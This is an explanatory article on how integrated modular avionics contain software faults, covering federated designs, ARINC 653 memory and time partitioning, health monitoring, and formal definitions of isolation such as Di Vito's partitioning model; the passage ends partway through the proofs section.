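# Fault containment and partitioning in integrated modular avionics

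## A separate computer for each function: avionics before the 1990s

Avionics are the electronic systems that help an aircraft's crew fly, navigate, communicate and monitor the aircraft. Engineers divide this work into functions. The autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold a heading, an altitude or a planned path. The autothrottle sets engine thrust, usually to hold a speed. The flight management system works out the route, with its altitudes and speeds, and passes targets to the autopilot and autothrottle. The displays show the pilots where the aircraft is and what it is doing. Smaller functions include the weather radar and the yaw damper, which uses the rudder to reduce side-to-side swinging of the nose.

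On many modern airliners, several of these functions share computers, networks and input/output, an arrangement called integrated modular avionics (IMA). A software error in one function may then disturb another running on the same machine. Partitioning refers to the hardware and software mechanisms that prevent this. Older aircraft had the same protection without such mechanisms because their functions ran on separate computers.

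### One function, one computer

The older design is called a federated architecture. Each function has its own computer and exchanges only data with the others. There are usually several copies of that computer, because a function that matters to safety has to survive the loss of a processor. The computer scientist John Rushby (1999), in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA, gives typical numbers: four or more copies for primary flight control and displays, three for the autopilot and automatic landing, two for flight management and yaw damping, and one for the autothrottle. The major functions of a large airliner could use as many as 50 processors in total.

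The copies guard against hardware failure. If one of three autopilot computers burns out, the other two keep working. The copies are little use against a programming mistake, because three computers running the same program on the same inputs will all make the same error. That error doesn't spread to the displays because the autopilot's computers are separate from those used for other functions.

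### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a defect or its physical cause. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces, and a failure is wrong service, seen from outside. For example, if a programmer forgets to check the length of an incoming message, that omission is a fault, and it may lie dormant for years. When an over-long message arrives and overwrites the stored altitude target, the wrong target is an error. If the autopilot then descends towards the wrong altitude, it has failed. If another check catches the wrong target first, there is a fault and an error but no failure. Fault containment means keeping the effects of a fault inside the part of the system where it arose.

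Aviation authorities require effort in proportion to how bad a software failure could be, rather than proof that the software is free of faults. DO-178B, the guidance that the standards body RTCA published in 1992, defines five assurance levels for that effort. Level A applies where failure could contribute to a catastrophe, such as the loss of the aircraft. Level B covers hazardous failures, which severely cut safety margins or could seriously injure a few people. Level C covers major failures, which noticeably add to the crew's workload, and Level D covers minor ones. Level E covers failures that have no effect on safety.

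Severity is only half of the matter, because an aircraft can usually survive the loss of one function and may not survive the loss of two. Certification therefore requires failures to be independent, as well as individually improbable, wherever their combination could be catastrophic. For a catastrophic outcome, US guidance from the 1980s onwards asked for a probability of around one in a billion per flight hour, or less. No single computer comes near that figure. Designers reach it by multiplying:

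P(A and B both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

Suppose, using invented but reasonable numbers, that the autothrottle and the automatic landing function each fail once in 100,000 flight hours, and that losing both in the same hour would be catastrophic. If the failures are independent, the probability of losing both in a given hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, which is below the limit of one in a billion. If one autothrottle failure in a hundred also disables the landing function, the probability becomes 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷, which is a thousand times higher and a hundred times the limit. Making the autothrottle ten times more reliable would reduce this only to 10⁻⁸, still ten times the limit.

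Failure rates like these suit hardware that wears out. Testing cannot measure such a rate for software, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years, so an assurance level takes the place of a measured rate. The multiplication argument still applies to software: if one function can disturb another, a much larger factor replaces a tiny one in the product.

### Why the gap worked

Separate computers blocked nearly all the paths by which a fault in one function could affect another, without anyone having to design that protection. The autothrottle's processor had no connection to the autopilot's memory, so a bug in the autothrottle could not write to it. If the autothrottle's program got stuck in a loop, it used up only its own processor's time. Rushby (2001) points out in *Modular Certification* that this also made certification easier, because the systems interacted so little that engineers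 could develop the certification case for each one more or less separately.

The separate computers still exchanged data, so each function had to guard against bad data from the others. Rushby's example is a thrust reverser, the device that redirects engine thrust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing. It may use sensor data from the engine controller, but its designers include a check that the data are intact and recent, and a safe response if they are not. Much of this knowledge was informal. One common practice was to set a value to zero after reading it from a buffer (memory that holds data in transit), so that the program could detect on the next read whether the value had been updated.

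Checks of this kind catch data that are missing, stale or garbled, but they are much less effective against a fresh, well-formed number that is wrong. The computers in a federated aircraft could pass such a number to one another over their normal data links, and their physical separation did not prevent this.

The gap between computers also did not prevent interactions that were missing from the interface diagrams. Rushby gives the example of Concorde's tyres. In normal operation, a tyre affects the rest of the aircraft through the wheel and through the heat it gives off after retraction, and an engineer could write down all of these interactions. But a disintegrating tyre proved able to pierce the fuel tanks in the wing. Failures can cross the boundaries that engineers draw for normal operation, and Rushby concludes that it is infeasible to certify any component wholly apart from its aircraft.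 The more limited hope for software is that a failed program can affect its neighbours only through the data it sends and by doing its own job badly.

### What separation cost

The obvious drawback of using separate computers was the amount of hardware. Each computer had to be bought, mounted, powered, cooled and maintained, and it added weight to every flight. Each function also typically ran on its own unique platform, so engineers had to develop and certify software for dozens of different platforms and could seldom move a program from one to another.

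All those processors bought less spare capacity than one might expect. A spare in the flight management system could not stand in for a dead one in the autopilot, and a single faulty processor in the wrong function might be enough to keep the aircraft on the ground, perhaps at an airport with no suitable workshop. With a pool of shared processors, an airline could keep flying as long as enough healthy ones remained in total, and put off the repair until the aircraft next reached its maintenance base. (In the shared systems of 1999, functions took their places on processors at start-up. Reassigning them in flight was still a prospect.)

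Without barriers inside each box, any part of the software might disrupt the rest, so all the software in a Level A function had to meet Level A. That discouraged designers from adding anything inessential, including features that might have made flying safer, such as continuous self-testing or advisory messages to the pilot.

Rushby argues that the separation itself did harm, so waiting for computers to get cheaper would not fix all of the federated design's problems. Lower prices could answer most of the objections above, and the design had years of good service behind it.

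Rushby's example is the autopilot and the autothrottle. The autopilot controls pitch and the autothrottle controls thrust, but each affects both speed and flight path. When the nose rises, the aircraft slows, so the autothrottle adds power. The extra power disturbs the flight path, so the autopilot corrects the pitch, and the speed changes again. No higher-level function managed both. Rushby quotes A. A. Lambregts, an FAA specialist in flight controls, who called the result "a notorious coupling problem familiar to every pilot", at its worst in turbulence or wind shear. On older Boeing 747s, the remedy was to switch the autopilot to a mode that only held altitude. On later aircraft, engineers reduced the problem to an acceptable level in cruise after difficult and expensive development. That work also produced a new mode for changing flight level, first fitted to the Boeing 757 and 767. Its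 logic relied on assumptions that held only in some operations, and in a number of incidents it did not carry out the pilot's command properly.

Such patches multiplied the modes and submodes that pilots had to track. Rushby links them to "mode confusion", in which the crew believes the automation is doing one thing when it is doing another. He notes that investigators have attributed many fatal crashes to human-factors problems of this kind.

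The engineering half of this argument is convincing, but the link to the crashes is Rushby's own inference, and he hedges it. Moving two uncoordinated programs onto one processor also does not coordinate them. Someone still has to write a controller that handles pitch and thrust together, although IMA makes that easier. Even so, the argument shows that separate computers had a safety drawback as well as a high cost.

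### What sharing puts at risk

Running two functions on one processor creates two hazards that federated aircraft did not have. The first is corruption, in which a fault in one function may alter another's program or data, or send commands to its devices. The second is denial of service, in which a faulty function may monopolise or halt the processor or the network, so that other functions cannot do their work on time.

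Rushby gives several reasons to doubt that careful certification is enough to stop faults from spreading between functions that share a computer. The functions may have different assurance levels, so a fault in lightly checked Level D software could make a Level A function fail. Raising everything on the machine to Level A is one solution, but it loses much of the saving from sharing. Even two Level A programs can interfere with each other, because it is much harder to show that a program never does anything unintended than to show that it does its job. If one function briefly overflows into another's memory, it may still work perfectly itself, so its own tests are unlikely to reveal the problem. A corrupted function is also often worse than one that stops, since pilots can more easily take over from an autopilot that switches itself off than from one that keeps flying with altered numbers.

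Rushby's real-world example of corruption is Phobos 1, a Soviet spacecraft that stopped communicating on its way to Mars in September 1988. By his account, a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight control function. He cites a 1989 item in *Nature* and a 1990 *New Yorker* article.

Other histories describe the loss differently, which weakens it as an example. According to NASA's *Beyond Earth* (2018), a chronicle of deep-space missions, controllers meant to send a routine command on 29 August to switch on a gamma-ray spectrometer. Because of a programming error, they sent a command that turned off the system that kept the probe correctly oriented. The solar panels drifted away from the Sun, the probe lost power, and it did not respond at the next scheduled contact on 2 September. RussianSpaceWeb's *The Fobos mission* attributes the loss to a missing digit in a large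 batch of commands, which nobody had tested on the ground because the prototype system was not running at the time. It also reports a version in which the bad command started a ground-test routine that engineers had not had time to erase, and that routine ended by switching off attitude control. The Space Review likewise describes a single wrong character, and adds that the flight operating system lacked appropriate safeguards.

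The faulty command seems to be the better-supported explanation, which would mean that Phobos 1 was not a case of one program improperly accessing another's memory. The probe carried out an order that had arrived by the proper radio link. Protecting the flight control memory would have made no difference, but a rule that kept instrument commands from reaching the attitude control system might have helped.

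On 7 May 1994, a computer problem on the American probe Clementine caused a thruster to fire until the propellant was gone. The probe had finished mapping the Moon and was due to fly past an asteroid. According to NASA, the firing left it tumbling at about 80 revolutions per minute. Rushby attributes the failure to a software fault that sent unchecked garbage over a bus (a shared data line), where a device interpreted it as a command to fire all the thrusters without limit. *Lessons from Mistakes*, a short engineering piece, describes a different mechanism, in which the computer froze just after a command to fire a thruster. The "watchdog" routine that should have cut off excessive firing could not run because it was a program on the same computer.

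The two versions may fit together, one explaining why the firing began and the other why nothing ended it. A freeze is plausible. The National Academies' *Mission Implementation*, part of a review of the project, records that Clementine flew before its team had written and tested all the software, and that its computer crashed numerous times. If the watchdog account is right, this is a clear case of denial of service, in which a protective function failed because it depended on the same processor as the fault it was meant to stop. A later probe, NEAR, had a hardware watchdog. When NEAR's computer crashed in a similar way, its thrusters fired thousands of times, but the watchdog immediately cut off each firing and the spacecraft survived.

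Hardware alone is no guarantee either. A watchdog timer is commonly a countdown that working software keeps resetting and that forces a restart if it reaches zero. Rushby reports that a design fault on the Venus orbiter Magellan left a program in a loop that did nothing except reset the timer, so other parts of the spacecraft had to force the restart. These probes show that such faults can have ordinary causes, but none of them went through anything like an airliner's certification, so they are little evidence of how often such faults would occur in an aircraft.

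What must engineers build into a shared computer to restore the fault containment that separate boxes provided automatically? Some AI researchers have proposed dividing AI into separate services with bounded tasks. If developers did this, would the boundaries between services be enough to contain faults?

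## The first shared flight computers and ARINC 653, in the 1990s

The Boeing 777 entered service in 1995 as the first airliner with a highly integrated avionics system. Honeywell supplied its core, the Airplane Information Management System (AIMS), which occupies two cabinets of plug-in circuit modules. The functions in a cabinet share its power supply and input/output, and some also share processors. Aviation Today's *Boeing Integrated Avionics Takes Another Step Forward* (2003) lists ten AIMS functions: flight management, navigation, flight deck communications, primary displays, thrust management, central maintenance, condition monitoring, flight data acquisition, a quick access recorder and data conversion. The primary flight computers, which turn the pilots' control movements into commands for the control surfaces, remained separate.

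The AIMS software was large for its time. According to APEX's magazine article *Ahead by a Century*, it had 613,000 lines of code, almost a quarter of the 777's total, while the entire earlier Boeing 747-400 had 400,000. Witwer (1996), in *Systems integration of the 777 airplane information management system (AIMS)*, called AIMS the most complex integration job Honeywell's air transport division had ever taken on.

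In *SAFEbus*, two of the company's engineers, Hoyme and Driscoll (1993), set out the reasons for sharing. They expected sharing to reduce the weight, power use and maintenance of separate boxes. Boeing had also set a demanding target for how many days a 777 could keep flying after a failure before it needed repair.

For safety, the designers of the first shared flight computers tried to make each function's surroundings in the cabinet as much like its old separate box as possible, even if a neighbouring function contained a design error. They concluded that the way to do this was to fix the use of memory and time in advance. Otherwise, engineers could certify a function only after considering every combination of events and failures in all the others. Ten functions that can each be either working or failed have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, even without considering when each failure happens.

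### A standard interface

AIMS was one manufacturer's design. ARINC, a company founded by airlines in 1929, published avionics standards, including one that defined a common interface between a flight computer's operating system and its hosted applications, which are programs that perform all or part of an aircraft function on a shared platform. With a common interface, different suppliers can write applications that run side by side on the same hardware, and can move them to another aircraft with less rework.

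The airlines' engineering committee adopted the standard, ARINC Specification 653, on 4 October 1996, when the 777 was already flying, and the first release followed in 1997. ARINC's *Avionics Application Software Standard Interface* (2005) is the second revision of the standard's main part. The 2019 edition of that part added services for multicore processors. SAE International now publishes the standard, and its *Avionics Application Software Standard Interface, Part 1, Required Services* (2024) is the current edition of the main part.

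Applications use the interface by calling services, such as sending a message or waiting until their next period. *Refinement-based Specification and Security Analysis of Separation Kernels* (Zhao, Sanán and colleagues, 2017) counts 57 services in one version of the main part of ARINC 653. They cover partitions, the processes inside them, time, communication and error handling. Engineers allocate memory, time and message channels to each partition when they build the system, so applications don't compete for these in flight.

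ARINC warns that compliance with the standard does not ensure robust partitioning, the certification term for partitioning shown to hold even when a hosted application misbehaves. An operating system could provide all the required services and still let one application overwrite another's memory. The hardware and the software that controls it must provide that protection.

### Keeping memory separate

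A partition is the protected share of memory, processor time and devices given to one hosted application. Spatial partitioning prevents software in one partition from changing another partition's code or private data, or from commanding that other partition's devices.

The usual method relies on two processor modes. The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs in supervisor mode and can execute every instruction, including those that change memory protection or set the timer. Applications run in user mode. If an application tries to execute one of those instructions, the attempt causes a trap, in which the processor stops the application and transfers control to the kernel.

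Every memory access in user mode goes through the memory management unit (MMU), a circuit that checks addresses and usually translates them as well. It does this using tables that only the kernel can change. Suppose that memory comes in pages of 4,096 bytes, a size available on the PowerPC processors that Krodel (2004) examined for the FAA in *Commercial Off-The-Shelf Real-Time Operating System and Architectural Considerations*. Counting from zero, address 20,500 is byte 20 of page 5. If the partition's table maps page 5 to physical page 112, a write to that address goes to

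112 × 4,096 + 20 = 458,772

in the physical memory. Another partition can use address 20,500 too, but its own table sends page 5 somewhere else. A program with a corrupted pointer can therefore damage its own partition's memory, or it can hit a page for which it has no valid entry. In the second case the MMU blocks the access and the kernel takes over. ARINC requires that at most one partition have write access to any given area of memory.

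All this depends on the tables being correct. Krodel advises setting them before the applications start and not changing them afterward. He also suggests checking them for overlapping areas and wrong permissions, using a tool independent of the software that generates them.

Partitions also take turns using the processor's registers, the small stores that hold the numbers it is working on. When the kernel suspends a partition, it copies the registers to memory reserved for that partition, then loads the values it saved earlier for the next one. The suspended program later resumes exactly where it stopped. Rushby describes an alternative that takes less work for partitions that always finish within their allotted time. The kernel restarts them from a known state each time, so it doesn't have to save everything. With either method, the kernel must account for even minor registers. If one partition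 changes how the processor rounds fractions and the kernel fails to reset this, the next partition's arithmetic may change slightly, even though no other partition has altered its memory.

On most processors, a program operates a device by reading and writing particular memory addresses, so the MMU can reserve the device for one partition. But many fast devices, such as disks, use direct memory access: software gives the device an address, and the device then writes the data to memory itself. On some designs those writes bypass the MMU, so a faulty program that could not write to its neighbour's memory directly could do so through a disk controller. To prevent this, Rushby suggests cutting or hard-wiring some of the device's address lines so that it can reach only its own partition's memory, or putting the device on a private bus connected to the main one through a small shared memory. Many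 later processors have a second MMU that uses tables to restrict which memory each device can reach.

Two partitions can safely read the same sensor, but a device that accepts commands is harder to share, because one partition may leave it unusable for the other. Rushby proposes a separate partition that controls the device and checks each request. The other partitions then depend on that partition's software, so it needs a matching level of assurance.

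### Checks in the program instead of the hardware

Software fault isolation can separate memory without an MMU. A tool examines an application's machine code before it runs. If the tool can determine the destination of a write or jump, it checks that destination once, in advance. If the destination depends on a value calculated while the program runs, the tool inserts instructions to check the value just before it is used. Rushby cites a measurement from the 1990s in which an optimised version of these checks slowed programs by only 4 per cent.

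Communication between partitions can also have much lower overhead this way, since the processor doesn't have to switch tables. That is less of an advantage in aircraft, where a partition often has to wait for its scheduled turn anyway. However, engineers must analyse every application and reanalyse it when it changes, whereas they can certify an MMU and kernel once for all applications. Good automatic tools would shift much of that effort to certifying the tools.

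One might expect inserted checks to be weaker against radiation, which can flip a bit in memory after the analysis has approved an address. An MMU checks each access as it happens. Rushby shows that the difference is small. Let p be the probability that a bit flip hits any one application, and let x be the probability that such a hit makes that application damage one of its n neighbours. Assume that the neighbours are equally likely victims. An application's total risk is then

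p + n × p × (x/n) = p(1 + x)

The n cancels because having more neighbours adds possible sources of damage but makes each one less likely to affect this particular application. If x is 1 in 100, sharing the processor raises the risk by 1 per cent.

A bit flip in the MMU may be worse, because one wrong translation entry can repeatedly send a partition's writes into another partition's memory. Krodel describes a project in which engineers noticed that some of the PowerPC's translation registers lacked parity, an extra bit that reveals when another bit has flipped. Rushby would prefer a much simpler MMU, ideally with fixed values wired in, but manufacturers build the MMU into the processor and design it for general-purpose computing.

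Hardware protection still seems the better default for a computer that runs applications from many suppliers, because it does not depend on analysing each program correctly. Software fault isolation seems more useful as an addition, for example to separate a critical program from a few optional features on the same processor.

### Keeping time separate

Temporal partitioning deals with denial of service, the other hazard of a shared computer. It prevents software in one partition from affecting the service that another partition receives from shared resources, including the timing of that service.

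ARINC 653 schedules partitions with a major frame, a fixed schedule that repeats for as long as the computer runs. Each partition has one or more windows in the frame, each with a set start and length. Partitions have no priorities, so an urgent one can't preempt another. The length of the frame is a multiple of the least common multiple of the partitions' periods. If one partition must run every 50 ms and two others every 100 ms, the frame can be 100 ms long.

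A timer enforces the schedule. Before starting a partition, the kernel sets the timer to go off at the end of the window. When it does, the processor interrupts the running program and returns control to the kernel, which switches to the next partition. An application in user mode cannot reset or disable this timer. (AIMS did without it. SAFEbus, the data bus inside each cabinet, ran to a timetable of its own, and entries in that timetable triggered the switch between applications.)

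This invented example has three partitions. The displays run for 20 ms in every 50, flight management for 30 ms in every 100, and maintenance for 25 ms in every 100. That leaves 5 ms spare in each 100 ms frame. Flight management normally sends the displays a new route message 45 ms into the frame. The displays read the latest message at the start of each of their windows, and the engineers have decided not to trust a message more than 100 ms old. In the frame that begins at 0 ms, flight management enters an endless loop at 30 ms, before sending its message. The table leaves out the short time that switching takes.

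| Time (ms) | Partition | Time received | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | Displays | 20 ms, in full | Route message is 55 ms old and valid |
| 20–50 | Flight management | 30 ms, in full | Loop begins at 30 ms; no new message |
| 50–70 | Displays | 20 ms, in full | Old message is now 105 ms old and invalid |
| 70–95 | Maintenance | 25 ms, in full | Works normally |
| 95–100 | None | – | Spare time |
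| 100–120 | Displays | 20 ms, in full | Message is 155 ms old and invalid |
| 120–150 | Flight management | 30 ms, in full | Kernel detects the missed deadline and restarts the partition |
| 150–170 | Displays | 20 ms, in full | Message is 205 ms old and invalid |
| 170–195 | Maintenance | 25 ms, in full | Works normally |

The timer stops the loop from taking processor time from the displays and maintenance, however long it runs. Without the timer, they would have received no processor time after 30 ms. The displays still lose their route data, as they would have if flight management had crashed on its own separate computer.

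Inside its windows, each partition schedules its own processes, usually by priority. A process that becomes ready can interrupt a lower-priority one in the same partition. This second level of scheduling gives programmers some flexibility without disturbing the frame. But a runaway high-priority process can starve the others in its partition of processor time, because partitioning does not protect processes in the same partition from one another.

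Fixed windows can delay a program's response to input. If a pilot presses a key meant for flight management at 51 ms, the program cannot respond until 120 ms, even if the processor is idle in between. Rushby considers switching partitions about 1,000 times a second, so that each would seem to have a slower processor to itself. Ordinary processors of the 1990s would have spent all their time switching. The designers of specialised processors then in development believed theirs would spend no more than 5 to 10 per cent of their time on it. Krodel describes another proposal, in which low-importance background work fills the idle time, but there is a delay in switching back when the window's owner needs the processor again.

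The timer controls which partition has the processor, but a partition can lose time in other ways. If a device interrupts the processor on behalf of partition A during B's window, even a brief response takes time from B, and a faulty device might interrupt constantly. Data transfers for A can also slow B's access to memory. Rushby therefore argues that, under a fixed schedule, programs should check their devices during their own windows instead of waiting for interrupts, and that a transfer should not continue into another partition's window. Contents left in a shared cache, the processor's small fast memory, can also slow the next partition.

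For the same reason, one partition cannot make an ordinary function call to another. The caller would have to wait for an answer, perhaps from a partition that had failed. Instead, it leaves a request, continues running, and checks for a reply in a later window.

Processors can have design faults that defeat these measures. Rushby cites 102 bugs reported in versions of Intel's x86 processors up to 1995, and mentions reports of commodity chips that certain user-mode instructions could halt or freeze. A timer interrupt cannot restore control if the frozen processor does not respond to it. On a shared computer, such a fault stops every function, whereas on a dedicated computer it stops only one.

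### Ports and permitted channels

Under ARINC 653, partitions exchange messages through two kinds of ports. A sampling port holds only the latest message, which the receiver can read several times. This suits a value such as airspeed, where an old reading is of little interest once there is a new one. A queuing port keeps messages in order until the receiver takes them out, which suits commands or maintenance reports, where each message matters. Queues have a fixed size, so programmers must decide what the sender does when one is full.

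For a sampling port, engineers set a refresh period, the maximum age at which a message still counts as valid. When an application reads the port, the operating system returns the message and indicates whether it is valid. In the example above, the refresh period was 100 ms, so the message became invalid between the first and second display windows. The application must then handle the invalid message, perhaps by removing the route from the screen or marking it as old.

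"Valid" refers only to the message's age, so a wrong route sent on time would still pass, as it could between separate computers. Age is also only a rough guide to whether a reading is still good. Rushby points out that a one-second-old altitude is much less useful during landing than in cruise, and that the sender usually has more information about this than the receiver. He favours a proposal by the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, in which the sender states how long each value will remain accurate enough. For example, if an engine's oil temperature can change by at most 1 per cent of its range per second, and the receiver needs it to within 0.5 per cent, a perfectly accurate reading is good for 0.5 / 1 = 0.5 seconds. This suits quantities that change at different rates better than a single age limit does, but it still relies on a correct reading and a correct estimate of how fast the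 quantity can change.

An application sends a message to one of its own ports without specifying where the other partition is. The ports are connected by a permitted channel, a communication path allowed between two functions. The system integrator, the company or team that puts the applications together, lists these channels in configuration tables. If an application tries to use a channel that isn't in the tables, the operating system blocks the attempt and logs an error.

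The message must cross from one protected memory to another, and Krodel compares several ways to do this. The kernel can copy it directly or through a buffer of its own. Using the buffer takes longer but makes the rules for full and empty queues simpler to implement and check. The kernel can also avoid copying by giving the sender write access to a shared area during its window and the receiver read access during its own. This saves time on large messages but requires changing the memory protection in flight. Rushby adds that each pair of partitions needs a separate buffer, since otherwise partition A could overwrite B's message to C.

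The tables also record each partition's memory, windows, devices and responses to errors. The tables must be in memory that no application can change. Some systems hold several sets of tables and switch between them after a particular event. Krodel's example is a set that suspends a faulty partition and runs a simpler substitute to get the aircraft home. The tables give the integrator much control over the system, and a mistake in them can create an unwanted path that the kernel will enforce.

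### Responding to errors

The health monitor is the platform service that detects errors and applies a preset response. ARINC 653 sorts errors into three levels. A process-level error, such as a division by zero or a missed deadline, affects one process in an application. A partition-level error, such as a failed start-up, affects a whole partition. A module-level error, such as a power failure, affects the whole computer.

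An application can supply its own handler for process errors, which may log the error, stop the process, or restart it. For a partition error, the health monitor can restart the partition or leave it idle while the others continue. For a module-level error, it can restart or shut down the computer, along with every partition on it. The integrator chooses the responses in the configuration tables. If the integrator classifies one application's error as a module-level error, the response will spread a fault that the memory and time protection had contained.

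Restarting a partition works best when the cause was temporary, such as a bit flip or an unusual sequence of inputs. If the same input arrives again after the restart, the same bug may cause the same loop, so the integrator may prefer to stop the partition after several attempts.

Handling an error also takes time, and Krodel notes that this time should come from the window of the partition with the error, even when the operating system does the work. In the example, flight management missed its deadline when its window ended at 50 ms, but the restart waited until 120 ms so that it took no time from the displays or maintenance.

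### Why a small kernel is easier to trust

Any software that runs in supervisor mode can change the MMU's tables or the timer, so a bug there can break the partitioning for every partition. Rushby compares two ways to build the system. In one, a full operating system runs beneath all the partitions, much as on a desktop computer, so the partitioning depends on its file handling, networking and device software. In the other, only a small kernel runs beneath the partitions, and each partition contains whatever other operating system services it needs. A bug in one partition's file software then stays in that partition. A critical application can also keep its own services to a minimum, while a less critical one uses something close to a commercial operating system.

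Calls from a partition to the small kernel take time because the processor must change mode, save registers and check values, and several early systems of this type had disappointing performance. The main benefit is that there is less code to examine. Krodel reports a limit of 4,000 lines on the code that isolates partitions, set so that the US National Security Agency could manage its analysis of systems at the highest level of security certification. This analysis uses mathematical methods, and the effort tends to grow faster than the size of the system. The limit was for security work, and no rule required it for airliners, but it shows roughly how much code seemed practical to analyse this way in 2004.

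A small kernel can still contain errors. Zhao and colleagues compared one commercial and two open-source kernels with a mathematical model of ARINC 653 and found six ways for information to leak between partitions, some of them in the standard itself. Such leaks matter more for secrecy than for fault containment, but these had survived years of use and revision.

Partitioning also depends on a working processor and MMU and on correct configuration tables, none of which the kernel's line count includes. Rushby regards a partition that manages a shared device or file system as logically an extension of the kernel, because a bug in it could let one client write into another's data. Moving such software out of the kernel prevents it from breaking the basic memory protection, but engineers still have to show that it keeps its clients apart.

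## Defining, proving and testing isolation, from 1998

A kernel of a few thousand lines is small enough to examine closely, but engineers also need an exact statement of what it should achieve. "Partitions must not disturb one another" is not exact enough, because partitions that exchange messages affect one another by design.

### Two gold standards

In 1999 Rushby offered two definitions of partitioning and called each a gold standard. One requires the shared computer to contain faults as effectively as an imaginary system in which every partition has its own processor and devices, and every message between partitions travels on a dedicated line.

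Under this definition, partitioning doesn't have to stop a processor from burning out or a wrong altitude target from reaching the autopilot, because both could also happen with separate computers.

The comparison is a useful guide for the partitioning's designers but less useful to a supplier of flight management software, because the computer it describes is imaginary and can't be used for testing. Rushby credits three engineers at the avionics manufacturer Collins with an alternative, which requires a partition's software to behave and perform the same whatever the software in the other partitions does.

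The supplier can use this definition when testing on the real computer. If neighbouring programs make no difference, it doesn't matter whether their partitions hold working programs, faulty programs or nothing. The supplier can therefore load only flight management and expect the test results to hold after the integrator adds everything else.

Flight management needs data from other functions, so the supplier has to put stubs, small programs that supply inputs and accept outputs, in some of the other partitions. Those inputs are supposed to change what flight management does, which the Collins definition would forbid if taken literally. The definition therefore needs an exception for intended effects, and Rushby left the wording of that exception open. He considered the two definitions very similar for partitions that exchange nothing.

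*Use of Virtual Machines in Avionics Systems and Assurance Concerns* (Andersson, Chaki and de Niz, 2019), a study for the FAA, describes a way to make the exception precise. Engineers define an interface for each component and allow other components to affect it only through that interface. They verify each component against the interactions its interface allows, then verify the whole system as a set of components connected by their interfaces. The choice of stubs therefore matters. If an interface allows any altitude from 0 to 50,000 feet, the receiving program has to cope with wrong altitudes in that range as well, so a stub that always sends the correct altitude exercises very little of the interface.

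### Strict and safe protection

The Certification Authorities Software Team, a group of specialists from several aviation authorities, also distinguished strict from safe protection in its paper CAST-2. According to Rushby's summary in *Partitioning and Protection*, a set of workshop slides, component X is strictly protected from component Y if nothing Y does affects X's operation, and safely protected if nothing Y does affects X's safety properties. Partitioning is one way to provide protection.

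Suppose the displays normally take 11 ms to redraw the screen, but take 12 ms after the maintenance software has been busy. They are not strictly protected, because the maintenance software has changed their timing. If their only safety property is that each redraw finishes within 20 ms, and it always does, they are safely protected.

Safe protection is easier to achieve, but it depends on a complete list of X's safety properties, and someone has to review that list whenever X changes. Strict protection doesn't need the list, so it suits a computer whose manufacturer does not yet know which applications it will run.

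Protection can also be one-way. Rushby considered a processor that hosts one main function and a few minor services for it. Protecting the services would achieve little if the main function failed, so only the main function would need protection. He was unsure that this would make the mechanisms any simpler or cheaper, and computers that host several separate functions still need protection in both directions.

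### Noninterference

Computer security researchers already had a mathematical definition of isolation. Their concern was a computer with several users, some of whom must not learn what others are doing. In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a condition called noninterference. Take everything the computer ran, delete user u's instructions, and run the rest again. If user v ever sees a different result, u has interfered with v. In symbols, u does not interfere with v if, for every sequence of instructions w,

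O(⟦w⟧, v) = O(⟦P(w, u)⟧, v)

Here ⟦w⟧ is the system's state after it runs w, P(w, u) is w with u's instructions purged, and O(s, v) is what v can see in state s. This is close to the Collins definition, with an emptied partition in place of u.

Noninterference rules out eavesdropping as well as unwanted writing, which is more than aviation safety rules require. Cesarano, Cotroneo and De Simone (2022), in *Towards Assessing Isolation Properties in Partitioning Hypervisors*, point out that DO-178C, the 2011 successor to DO-178B, forbids a component from contaminating another's code, data or input/output. It does not require protection against eavesdropping.

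In other respects noninterference is too strict for an aircraft, because it would prohibit even the channels that are permitted. In *A Formal Model of Partitioning for Integrated Modular Avionics*, a study for NASA, Di Vito (1998) considered exempting these channels but saw a risk of exempting too much. He kept the idea of deleting instructions and used it to compare a shared computer with separate ones.

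### Di Vito's comparison

The model starts with a list C of all the commands that the shared computer runs, in order, each labelled with the application it belongs to. D(C) is the trace, a list of the values that those commands compute. K(C, a) keeps only the commands that belong to application a, and K(D(C), a) keeps only the values that a computed. (Di Vito calls this function P, but it keeps one application's commands, whereas P in the security formula removes one user's.) Partitioning works if, for every application a,

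K(D(C), a) = D(K(C, a))

The left side is a's share of the results when everything runs on the shared computer. The right side is the result of running a's commands alone on a separate, identical computer. The equation is a mathematical version of the comparison with separate computers that Rushby published the following year. NASA researchers had earlier used a similar comparison in reverse, judging a group of replicated computers by whether it gave the same results as a single one.

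Di Vito's example has two applications, A and B. Each reads a sensor, adds 1, stores the result and sends it to an actuator. A's sensor reads 7 and B's reads 12. By mistake, both store their results in memory location 1001. The computer suspends A after it has stored its result, runs B, and then returns to A.

| Step | Command | Value in the trace | Location 1001 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reads its sensor | 7 | – |
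| 2 | A adds 1 and stores the result | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | B reads its sensor | 12 | 8 |
| 4 | B adds 1 and stores the result | 13 | 13 |
| 5 | B sends the stored value | 13 | 13 |
| 6 | A sends the stored value | 13 | 13 |

A's values on the shared computer are 7, 8, 13. On a separate computer they would be 7, 8, 8. The two sides of the equation differ, so partitioning has failed, even though B's values (12, 13, 13) are the same in both cases.

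If A finishes before B starts, A sends 8 before B overwrites it, and the two sides of the equation are equal. A test that used only this order would pass even though the memory still overlaps, so a proof has to cover every order in which the commands might run.

Di Vito's proof relies on the rule that each memory location belongs to at most one application, and every command reads and writes only where its application has permission. In the proof, the shared computer and A's separate computer start with the same memory contents. If the next command belongs to A, it reads the same values on both machines, so it computes the same result. If it belongs to B, only the shared computer runs it, and it can write only to locations that A can't read. Either way, every location A can read still holds the same value on both machines. The same reasoning applies to each later command, so this remains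 true after any number of commands.

Di Vito applied this to three candidate designs, using PVS, a program that checks every step of a proof. The simplest design had fixed memory and no communication between partitions. Its proof needed about ten lemmas, or intermediate results.

Another design added shared registers, which the kernel saves and restores when it switches partitions. Tracking whether each value was in the registers or the save area made this proof much harder, and it took about 30 lemmas.

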